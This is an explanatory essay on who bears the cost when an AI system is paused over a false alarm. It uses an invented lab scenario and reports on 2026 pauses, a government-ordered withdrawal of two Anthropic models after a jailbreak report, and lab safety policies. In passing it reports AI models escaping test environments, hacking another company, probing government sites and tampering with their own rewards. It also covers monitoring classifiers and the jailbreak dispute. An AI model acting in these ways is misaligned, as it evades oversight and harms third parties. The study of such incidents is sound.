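# Who should bear the cost of a false alarm when an AI system is paused

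## What is a false alarm when an AI system is paused?

A pause is a deliberate halt to training, releasing or running an AI system, whether for minutes or for months. The company that builds the system may suspend its training, hold back its release or withdraw it from customers. A government may order any of these, and monitoring software can stop a single task before any person has looked at it. People order pauses because they fear some harm, such as a model breaking into computers it isn't authorized to access. A false alarm is a pause in response to a danger that did not exist or was not serious enough to justify stopping.

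AI companies have only recently begun to pause training. When OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, suspended part of its training in August 2026, the newsletter issue *OpenAI paces the frontier* noted that the company had never announced such limits before. OpenAI had paused again by late September and expected to "hit pause" more times as AI develops, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press report. Its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stopped some training over the summer and in November postponed the start of its next model. With pauses this frequent, some will prove unnecessary, and someone will bear the cost of each.

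In an invented case, unlike a real one, nobody can dispute what the danger was. Suppose a lab called Carrow is training a model. One night an engineer notices that the model has sent requests to an address outside its sealed test environment. She thinks there is about a one in five chance that it has found a way out. She wakes the head of research, who halts the run. Nine days later, Carrow's investigators establish that the address belonged to one of the lab's own servers, which a colleague had mislabelled, and the run starts again. The idle chips have cost Carrow $9 million. A hospital group that was waiting for the model to help read scans will get it nine days late.

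The engineer is the alarm-raiser, meaning the person who reports a danger, whether or not they have the power to stop anything. The head of research has stop authority, the recognised power to order a pause.

### Four kinds of pause

Carrow halted a training run. Large models first go through a long pretraining stage, in which they learn to predict text, and then through stages of reinforcement learning, in which they earn rewards for completing tasks. A company can halt training at either point. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to deploy, and a longer hold on its largest planned run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a halt of several weeks to the riskier reinforcement-learning tasks and a suspension of outside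 hacking tests on unreleased models. The November delay came at the pretraining stage. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put off the next model until at least January. A training halt takes nothing away from people who already use a product, but it delays development and leaves machines idle or doing something less useful.

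Carrow could instead have let the run finish and held back the release. OpenAI did this in 2019 with the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it was concerned about malicious uses. It later held back GPT-4 for seven months of alignment testing, which checks that a model behaves as its makers intend (both examples are from *OpenAI paces the frontier*). Labs now often delay only the wider release. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both given some models to selected partners first.

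Withdrawing a model that people already use is harsher, and it gets harsher the longer the model has been available. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early plan for such emergencies, cites two quick withdrawals. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta pulled its model Galactica after three days because it made things up. Neither had been available long enough for other companies to build much on it. The two Anthropic models that went offline in June 2026 are a more recent case. A withdrawal can also be partial, since a developer can block one user, cap the number of requests or disable a single feature before shutting a model down altogether.

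In the smallest kind of pause, software stops a single task. Anthropic built a classifier, a program that sorts suspicious activity from the rest, to monitor models during testing. When it detects an attempt to probe or escape the test environment, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. One mistaken stop does almost no harm. But the software monitors a great many tasks, and O'Brien and colleagues warn of "alert fatigue", in which the people on call see enough false positives that they start to assume the next alert is false too.

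### Four outcomes

For any kind of pause, the outcome depends on whether anyone stopped and whether the danger was real. Doctors sort screening test results in the same way.

| | The danger was real | There was no danger worth stopping for |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone paused** | Correct stop: Carrow's model was getting out, and the halt kept it in | False alarm: the address was Carrow's own server |
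| **Nobody paused** | Missed alarm: the model got out while the run went on | Correct continuation: the run went on, and the model had gone nowhere |

A missed alarm is any failure to pause when the danger was real, even if nobody noticed the danger. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. This incident led to the August pause reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Part of the harm fell on Hugging Face, which had no say in whether OpenAI paused. A false alarm, by contrast, mostly hurts the lab and those who deal with it, which may give a lab reason to fear false alarms more than it should.

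Real pauses fit the table less neatly than Carrow's, partly because someone has to decide which danger the pause was meant to prevent. KQED linked OpenAI's September pause to agents that had searched government websites in ways nobody had asked them to. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters story in The Jakarta Post, instead attributed the pause to a research model that had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. An investigator might find one of those dangers serious and the other trivial.

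The length of a pause matters too. If Carrow's investigators had traced the address on day two and then spent a week on paperwork, the first two days would be easier to justify than the last seven. OpenAI avoided some of this kind of delay in the summer by reviewing its research workloads one at a time and restarting each when it was safe.

Anthropic's November delay doesn't really belong anywhere in the table, because there was no alarm that could turn out to be false. The company wanted a higher standard of safety before it trained a stronger model. Lotz reported that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the delay. One can still ask whether the weeks of delay were worthwhile.

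### Reasonable at the time, unnecessary in hindsight

The engineer at Carrow thought there was one chance in five that the model was getting out. If her judgement is good, about four in five alarms like hers will be false. Carrow may still be right to pause every time, because the real one could be very bad and nobody can tell in advance which it is. The stopping threshold is the probability of real danger above which someone chooses to pause. Where to set it depends on how bad a needless pause is compared with a failure to pause when the danger is real. Any threshold short of certainty will produce some false alarms, so a lab that pauses often and has never had one is either very lucky or not checking whether its alarms were real.

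So we can ask of any pause whether the decision was sensible, given what the person knew and how long she had to find out more, and whether the danger existed. Either answer can be yes when the other is no. If Carrow's head of research had halted the run on a whim, on a night when the model happened to be escaping, the stop would have been correct even though the decision was poor.

OpenAI slowed its training in August partly because of what it called "preliminary evidence" that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. The decision would have been just as sound if later tests had shown that Astra fell short. The company's monitoring rule favours stopping even more strongly. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the teams on call have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the flag is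 false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Thirty minutes will sometimes be too short to clear a harmless event, so a team that follows the rule should expect to order some unnecessary pauses.

All this is hard to remember once people know the answer. After Carrow's staff have heard about the mislabelled server, the clue looks obvious, and the engineer who missed it in the middle of the night looks careless. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. It is fairer to judge her by what she could have found out in the time she had, given that waiting might have let the model escape.

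Reviewers can also mistake a real problem for a false alarm. Anthropic found that human reviewers had in some cases dismissed its automated monitors' warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, so the tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. A lab's count of its false alarms may therefore include some real problems.

### The danger that never shows

If the address in the Carrow story had really been on the open internet, with the model a few attempts away from reaching it, the engineers could have found and closed the gap during the nine days. A customer or an investor would still have seen nine lost days and no harm. Missed alarms are often easy to recognize because something breaks. When a correct stop prevents the harm, an outsider can easily take it for a false alarm. Emergency planners call this the preparedness paradox.

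Someone who ordered a pointless pause can always claim to have prevented a disaster, and the absence of one won't prove them wrong.

One way to learn what a precaution prevents is to go without it somewhere harmless. Anthropic did something like this for its efforts to keep flawed tasks out of training. In April 2026 the company froze changes to its reinforcement-learning tasks for about a month and flagged more than a tenth of those in use, for problems that included rewarding a model for cheating. Later, its researchers trained a model on 80 real tasks that allowed cheating, to see what it would do without such protection. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it would also tamper with its own reward. Several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to that degree in the same hacking simulations.

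That is decent evidence that the checks averted something, but weaker evidence of how much. The test model learned from a much higher concentration of bad tasks than the normal mix contained, and Anthropic was assessing its own work. The company says only that it suspects its quality control may have prevented worse incidents.

Carrow could use the same method by running a copy of the model in a properly sealed environment and checking whether it tries to reach the address again. The method works less well when a company has held back a release over misuse, because the danger depends on what other people would have done with the model. For example, nobody can now test what would have happened if the full GPT-2 had been public from the first day in 2019.

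### Who can lose

The cost of a pause can fall on at least five groups, whether or not the danger was real.

- The alarm-raiser may lose her colleagues' goodwill, a promotion, or simply the benefit of the doubt the next time she sees something odd.
- The holder of stop authority has to answer for the missed deadline, and may have had to act alone. In one of the scenarios that O'Brien and colleagues invented, a security team leader shuts a model down before dawn while the chief executive is asleep. The danger in that scenario is real. Had it been a harmless fault, the same person would have cut off every customer overnight for nothing.
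- The lab and its investors lose time, computing power and sometimes sales. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research from the tighter security, without giving a figure. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a good part of its lead for the sake of its mission. He called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One commenter there wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining anyway and would use the machines for later stages, in which case the delay costs a good deal less than it sounds. Outsiders have no easy way to check.
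- Customers lose a service they rely on, or wait longer for one they planned around. A shutdown can break the products they have built on a model, and O'Brien and colleagues think that in certain industries it could cost lives.
- People who would have benefited from the system lose too, and they are the hardest to count, since most of them will never know. At Carrow they are the patients whose scans wait. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that argues for slowing down, recalls that his own father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later.

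Rivals, meanwhile, can gain. A competitor that keeps going while Carrow stands still picks up nine days and perhaps the hospital group's contract.

### Who may stop, who takes the blame, who pays

Arguments about pauses often treat these three questions as one. At Carrow, the head of research has the authority to stop the run. People might blame her, the engineer, or the colleague who mislabelled the server. Carrow's shareholders pay the $9 million, and the hospital group bears the delay.

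Settling one of these matters does not settle the others. If Carrow had given the engineer her own power to halt runs, she would have avoided a phone call but been more exposed to blame afterwards. A promise not to punish her would make it easier for her to speak up next time but would not help the hospital. Carrow could also pay the hospital an indemnity, which covers a loss regardless of who was at fault, without deciding whether anyone had made a mistake. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues left open how companies should share the authority to stop a model and treated customer refunds as a separate problem.

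The difference between a reasonable decision and a correct one matters far more for blame than for payment. Fair blame depends on what the engineer and the head of research could have known that night. But the $9 million is gone and the scans are late even if everyone at Carrow behaved well.

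## Who paid when two Anthropic models were switched off in June 2026?

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic withdrew its two newest models from every customer because of a US government order, three days after releasing them. They stayed offline for nearly three weeks. Anthropic thought the danger was trivial, and the customers who lost the service had no say. Much of the dispute was public, so it is possible to tell who lost what, though seldom how much in dollars.

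### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 went to the general public, with strong safeguards against its use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service and is the company's largest outside investor, yet it took the finding to the government rather than directly to Anthropic, as the Miami Herald (2026) noted. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy,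 called the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the flaw, and the agency replied that Fable 5's guardrails could be stripped away, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable* (2026).

Accounts differ on what happened on Friday, June 12. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official describes hours of talks early that day in which the administration tried to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source on Anthropic's side describes a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and no details of the threat. According to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), Amodei asked for more time and information but did not promise to withdraw anything, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad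 decision". The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

The department barred foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. It did not order a shutdown, but the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to the two models and left its older ones running. Anthropic arguably chose to extend the loss to American customers, but it is hard to see what else it could legally have done that evening.

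The legal instrument was an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the law authorizes this use. The rule Commerce cited covers military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, but the order applied to nearly all foreigners. Also, someone who sends a chatbot a question receives only an answer, not the model itself.

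On June 26 the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 came back worldwide on July 1, at first only on Anthropic's own platforms. Mythos 5 returned only to US organisations that the government had approved, according to Newsday (2026).

### Was it a false alarm?

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the administration's side on X that weekend. According to Fortune's (2026) summary of his post, a highly credible partner of both the company and the government had found a jailbreak, officials had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and the government had acted reluctantly, only after he refused. After the NSA's review, officials felt they had "proof". They may also have been worried about China, as Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable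 AI restrictions* reports suspicions that a group linked to the country had accessed Mythos 5.

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, described a demonstration that had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any trick. The company also objected to the standard being applied, arguing that every safeguard in the industry can be bypassed by some narrow jailbreak, which unlocks a specific behaviour and little else. Nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, which would open up a wide range of hacking abilities. If a narrow jailbreak were reason enough to recall a model, Anthropic argued, developers would essentially have to stop releasing new ones.

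That is a good argument against recalling a model over just any jailbreak, but it doesn't show that the government's threshold for stopping a model was that low. Officials may have thought this jailbreak was unusually bad.

Later tests suggest that it wasn't. Over the next two weeks Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon. Many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models that Anthropic lists as tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. By Anthropic's account, researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, drew on an independent researcher's reading of Amazon's report and reached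 much the same view, that Fable 5 had been willing to repair deliberately insecure code.

If the danger was the Amazon jailbreak, the order looks like a false alarm, but the evidence comes mostly from one side. Anthropic ran the comparison and relayed the Center's opinion, and the government did not publish its technical findings at the time. The NSA's reported conclusion also sounds broader than the technique Anthropic describes. The jailbreak does little to explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose users already had a version with fewer safeguards. The suspicion about China would explain it, but comparing Fable 5 with other models cannot show whether that suspicion was right.

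Officials had reason to take the report seriously, because it came from a company with a strong commercial interest in having Fable 5 on sale, and the NSA had backed it. But they seem to have lacked a check on the most important point, whether other models could do the same thing. That check was quick, and Anthropic had a first answer by that evening. If Sacks is right that Amodei refused to fix the flaw, officials had some reason to doubt that more time would help. Still, the model had already been public for three days, and one more day would probably have been enough for the check.

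### What changed before the models came back

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the request to the older Opus 4.8. Fable 5 already had an unusually large "safety margin", meaning that Anthropic had set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so as to miss fewer dangerous ones. The new classifier flags even more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes users complaining within days that the model had got worse. If the technique was as innocuous as Anthropic maintains, customers put up with extra refusals for very little protection.

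Anthropic also promised to give designated government agencies early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to let them test the safeguards before a broad release. It will notify officials of significant jailbreaks, set up joint research teams and give the government computing power for its own tests. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports on a letter in which the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, set out the terms. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The Commerce Department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

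Anthropic had already worked with the government on testing before release for nearly two years, and an executive order earlier in June had set up a voluntary review of up to 30 days. After the June 12 order, however, a developer might reasonably wonder how voluntary the review was. That order did not cover OpenAI's models, but OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request while the controls on Anthropic were still in place.

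### The ledger

| | Lost | Got back or gained |
|---|---|---|
| **Customers** | Fable 5 for 19 days, and Mythos 5 for longer if they lacked government approval; time spent moving work to other models | Refunds for some, often partial; extra days of included use |
| **Anthropic** | Sales of its most expensive models; refunds; staff time | Permission to sell again, on conditions |
| **Cloud resellers** | Sales of the same models, for somewhat longer than Anthropic | No reported compensation |
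| **US government** | Some trust among AI companies, security firms and allies; a lawsuit to answer | Earlier access to new models; computing power for tests |

Nobody appears to have published a dollar total for any of these losses. Anthropic apologised to customers on June 12 and thanked them for their patience on June 30, but neither statement gives a figure for lost revenue or refunds.

Security teams had the most pressing complaint of any customers. They had been using Mythos to find flaws in their own systems before attackers could get similar tools. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than a hundred technology executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, wrote to the government that it had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it. Other businesses had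 to find every internal tool that might call one of the two models. Greenberg Traurig advised clients to check which of their foreign staff could reach the models, even indirectly, and warned that switching to another model might require its own compliance review.

Individual subscribers could ask for refunds. Tech Times' *US Government Pulls Anthropic's Fable 5 Offline* (2026) describes people who had upgraded to the top plan just to use Fable 5. Some said Anthropic had offered them only a partial refund, and others said it had refused them one because they cancelled too quickly. Anyone who had subscribed through Apple's App Store had to apply to Apple. *Fable 5被禁，Anthropic开始退钱了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, similarly reports that many users who had paid $220 found they could get back only half, and that they had until June 20 to apply.

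Anthropic had planned to include Fable 5 in paid plans for two weeks, until June 22, but subscribers got only about three days before it was switched off. When the model returned, Anthropic included it for just one more week, and TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days* pointed out the shortfall. The company then extended the period to July 12 and later to July 19. Subscribers ended up with more days than first planned, although they could spend only half of their weekly allowance on the model.

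Subscribers on the Pro plan and standard seats on Team plans later received a $100 credit. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion* (2026) describes it as a way to ease Fable 5's move from those plans' weekly limits to pay-as-you-go billing, rather than as compensation. Sood (2026), in *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all*, reports that the company attributed its phased rollout to unexpectedly high demand.

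At least one customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government. The American company, which has developers in Canada, filed on June 23 and asked a judge to vacate the order. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes its claim of "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. Legion did not blame Anthropic, which it said had only obeyed the order under threat of enforcement. Legion dropped the case after access returned, as its law firm confirmed in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (Spencer Fane, 2026), so the suit produced no ruling on whether the order was lawful. Consumers also sued Anthropic that month, but over a separate grievance, usage limits on its $200 plan, according to The Cryptonomist's *Anthropic AI subscription lawsuit* (2026).

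The order came at an awkward time for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors had just learned that the government could switch off its flagship product in an evening. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) put the chance of a listing before late May 2027 at about 78% after the order, down from 88%. Its pessimistic estimate of the company's value soon after listing fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion once the controls ended. The central estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion throughout. These figures come from a single forecaster, but later events supported the view that the order did little harm to the listing. Anthropic priced its shares on November 18, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch had expected. The company's fastest-growing product, the coding tool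 Claude Code, ran on older models that the order did not cover.

The cloud companies had even less control over events. On the night of the order, Amazon's cloud division said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Amazon, Google and Microsoft got Fable 5 back somewhat later than Anthropic's platforms did. Amazon bore part of the cost of its own alarm, as a reseller and as a shareholder. That exposure makes a frivolous report less likely. But Tech Times also calls Amazon a rival of Anthropic, and a rival might gain from the shutdown.

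The government's losses are the hardest to identify. Fortune (2026) reports that the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, wrote that it had already moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. Officials did have to answer a lawsuit and questions from Congress, and some European lawmakers cited the American "kill switch" as a reason to build up their own AI industry. A legal expert who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg Government asked why any developer would volunteer a model for testing if the results might lead to a shutdown. Anthropic did offer more testing afterwards, but it was negotiating for the return of its best product. The government ended June with more access to new models than it had at the start and has announced no payment to anyone, so if the alarm was false, the government still came out better placed than those affected by the pause it ordered.

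### A scale for jailbreaks

Both sides had argued about how serious the flaw was without a common way to measure it. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version within days of Fable 5's return. Anthropic describes the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale as running from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one before.

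Assessors score a jailbreak on four counts:

- Capability gain: how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill someone needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The scores add up to a provisional level. Assessors may raise that level if they think it understates the danger, but they may not lower it. If capability gain is zero, however, they stop there and record CJS-0.

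Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner already detects the flaw.

Amazon's finding would also have scored zero, going by Anthropic's own test results. Anthropic is proposing a rule that supports its side of the dispute, which may make readers sceptical. But Amazon, which raised the alarm, is helping to draft the rule, and officials seem to have skipped the comparison with existing tools. If such a scale had been in use on June 12, the NSA would have had to explain what an attacker could do with Fable 5 but not with GPT-5.5. Anthropic could then have disputed a specific claim instead of guessing at the contents of a secret file.

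The scale would not have settled every question, because assessors can disagree about how much more a technique might extract than its discoverer has shown. The NSA and Anthropic may have disagreed about exactly that. A jailbreak score also does not help with a suspicion that foreign hackers already have access. The draft is voluntary, too. Anthropic promises to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, but the draft sets no level at which a government should order a recall, and no government has agreed to wait for a score before acting.

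## Who can pause a model inside an AI lab, and who absorbs the cost?

The government forced the June shutdown, but AI companies ordered most of the other pauses of 2026 themselves. The leading labs have safety policies that set out when a model is too dangerous to train or release, and who decides. These policies are largely voluntary and were plainly written with missed alarms in mind. They explain in detail how a lab should justify continuing, but barely cover what happens after a pause that turns out to be unnecessary.

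### Who has to approve a model at Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, deals with catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps people with basic training make biological weapons. A designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, is in charge of carrying it out. The officer approves decisions to develop or release a model on the basis of the company's risk assessments, interprets the policy where it is unclear, and receives reports of violations.

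Approval is needed mainly for the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The report covers what the models can do, what protections are in place and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the officer make the "ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a say in who sits on the board, normally only hear about the decision. They have to approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little to the danger that rivals' models already pose.

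At Anthropic, the authority to pause a model is mostly the power to refuse approval. That works for a release that a company has spent months preparing, but it would have been little use to the engineer at Carrow in the middle of the night. Anthropic's policy has no procedure for halting a run at short notice, and it does not specify what happens when the chief executive and the officer disagree.

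Her position afterwards would be uncertain too. Anthropic promises to protect employees from retaliation when they report "potential noncompliance" with the policy. They can report anonymously, and to an executive who does not answer to the officer. The board gets a quarterly update on these reports, "whether substantiated or not", so the promise presumably covers mistaken reports. But the engineer at Carrow thought a model was escaping, not that anyone had broken a rule, and a model can escape while the company complies fully with its policy. On the policy's web page, Anthropic (2026) also describes a newer channel through which staff can ask informally whether something might be a violation, but this too covers only violations.

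The policy doesn't say who bears the cost of an unnecessary pause, and nobody is responsible for counting such pauses. Each Risk Report must look back at some past decisions, but these are limited to decisions to use a model internally, changes to safeguards and missed safety goals, so an unnecessary pause would not come up. The person who called for the pause would therefore avoid a formal review, but would also have no chance of being cleared by one.

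### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. Version 3.0, which replaced them on February 24, 2026, removed that unconditional commitment. It separates what Anthropic expects to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer commits to taking the industry-wide measures on its own.

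Anthropic's reason is a collective-action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all of them held back but each loses by holding back alone. If one careful lab pauses to build better safeguards while the others go on, the risk to the world falls by less than that lab had hoped, because the risk depends on all the labs together. The careful lab also falls behind. Anthropic writes that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and that the careful lab would lose its ability to do useful safety research on the strongest models. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

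Appendix A of the policy sets out the circumstances in which the company still promises to delay. These circumstances depend on what its competitors are doing.

- Anthropic is clearly ahead. It has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will. It will then delay as long as it needs to make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, unless it loses its significant lead first.
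- Every competitor with a highly capable model is careful. If there is strong evidence that all of them can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
- One competitor has a better precaution. If Anthropic could match it at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but it will not necessarily delay.

The promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, and that standard is demanding. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the pace of progress.

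When Anthropic is ahead, the appendix in effect limits the delay it will accept from a false alarm to the length of its lead. In a close race with at least one careless rival, Anthropic promises nothing, though that is arguably when the temptation to skip a pause is greatest. This may also be the usual situation, if Amodei is right that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

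In April the company said explicitly that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. It also writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover. I think the difference between this discretion and a binding promise matters most to whoever raises the alarm.

Under a binding rule, an employee who wants to pause a model only has to show that the rule applies, and any losses from the pause are attributed to company policy. If pausing is left to the company's discretion, someone has to argue for the particular pause, and that person is held responsible for it if the danger turns out not to exist.

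### Is it pointless to pause alone?

The strength of the collective-action argument depends on the danger. If the fear is that some lab will soon build a model that can design a new pathogen, one company's pause delays only its own contribution. But if a company's model is about to escape from its computers, pausing that model prevents the harm regardless of what rivals do. The Carrow alarm and the Hugging Face break-in were both of this second kind. The argument is a poor reason to ignore such an alarm, but it does explain why a false one hurts the lab, which loses time to its competitors and gains nothing in return.

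Even for the broader dangers, the case for a pause depends heavily on how far the lab falls behind its competitors. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, gives the illustrative odds of about an 80% chance that things go well if a careful lab moves quickly and gets to powerful AI first, and only a 60% chance if anyone else does. With those odds, it would be a bad bet for the careful lab to stop for good.

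The calculation is different for a short pause. If a six-week delay carried a one in ten chance of losing the lead, it would be worthwhile if it raised the careful lab's own chance of success from 80% to a little over 82%. With a 60% chance of success if the lead is lost, nine-tenths of 82.2% plus one-tenth of 60% comes to 80%. If the chance of losing the lead were one in two, the lab would need to become certain of success to keep the overall chance at 80%. Nobody knows the real figures, so two people who accept the same argument could reasonably disagree about a six-week pause.

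In the summer of 2026, OpenAI kept its largest run on hold until August 28 without any assurance that Anthropic, its main rival, would follow. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its August 18 announcement only days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down. OpenAI's pauses had begun before either statement. Anthropic did halt some of its riskier training tasks for several weeks that summer, but it was not slowing development broadly. It also had no plans to release an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared to be stronger than Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). OpenAI still released Astra at the start of September, so a pause of a few weeks evidently did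 not stop it from competing, although this is little evidence about the effect of a six-month pause.

Amodei's own strategy is also hard to reconcile with the idea that a lone pause achieves nothing. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a company that adopts a responsible practice puts pressure on its competitors to copy it. When recruiting, he asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If pauses spread in the same way, a lab that pauses alone achieves more than the policy's reasoning implies. Amodei still considers a general halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop it first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

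The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this strategy draws other companies into racing towards superintelligence, and considers Anthropic's idea of the top "woefully inadequate". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious about a deal. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. On this view, rivals who carry on are a reason to negotiate with them during the pause, and the United States has to accept the disadvantage of stopping first in order to be believed.

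### Who decides at OpenAI and the other labs

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under the 2025 version, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence about a model and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, who also answers for the company's revenue, makes the final decision or delegates it, and whoever decides can reject the group's recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

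OpenAI's framework refers employees with concerns to a separate company policy. Like Anthropic's, it does not assign the cost of a pause that proves unnecessary. It allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment.

OpenAI announced on August 18 that it would revise the framework to cover training and deployment together. Two weeks later it cleared Astra for release under the existing thresholds. The most significant change to stop authority was in the August announcement, which leaves the 30-minute decision on a critical alert to the safety, security and research teams. This puts the authority well below the chief executive and makes stopping the default. Someone who halts a run under this rule and turns out to be wrong has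 done what the company asked, which gives them real protection against blame. OpenAI does not say what happens to a team whose pauses keep proving needless.

Four other companies published similar frameworks in 2025, with less detail about who can stop what. At Google DeepMind, an internal governance body decides whether to approve a risky model. At Microsoft, the executives in charge of AI governance decide, and the company promises to pause development if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. Meta promises to stop developing a model that reaches its critical risk level. Elon Musk's xAI says it may temporarily shut down a system if leaving it running would make a catastrophe materially more likely.

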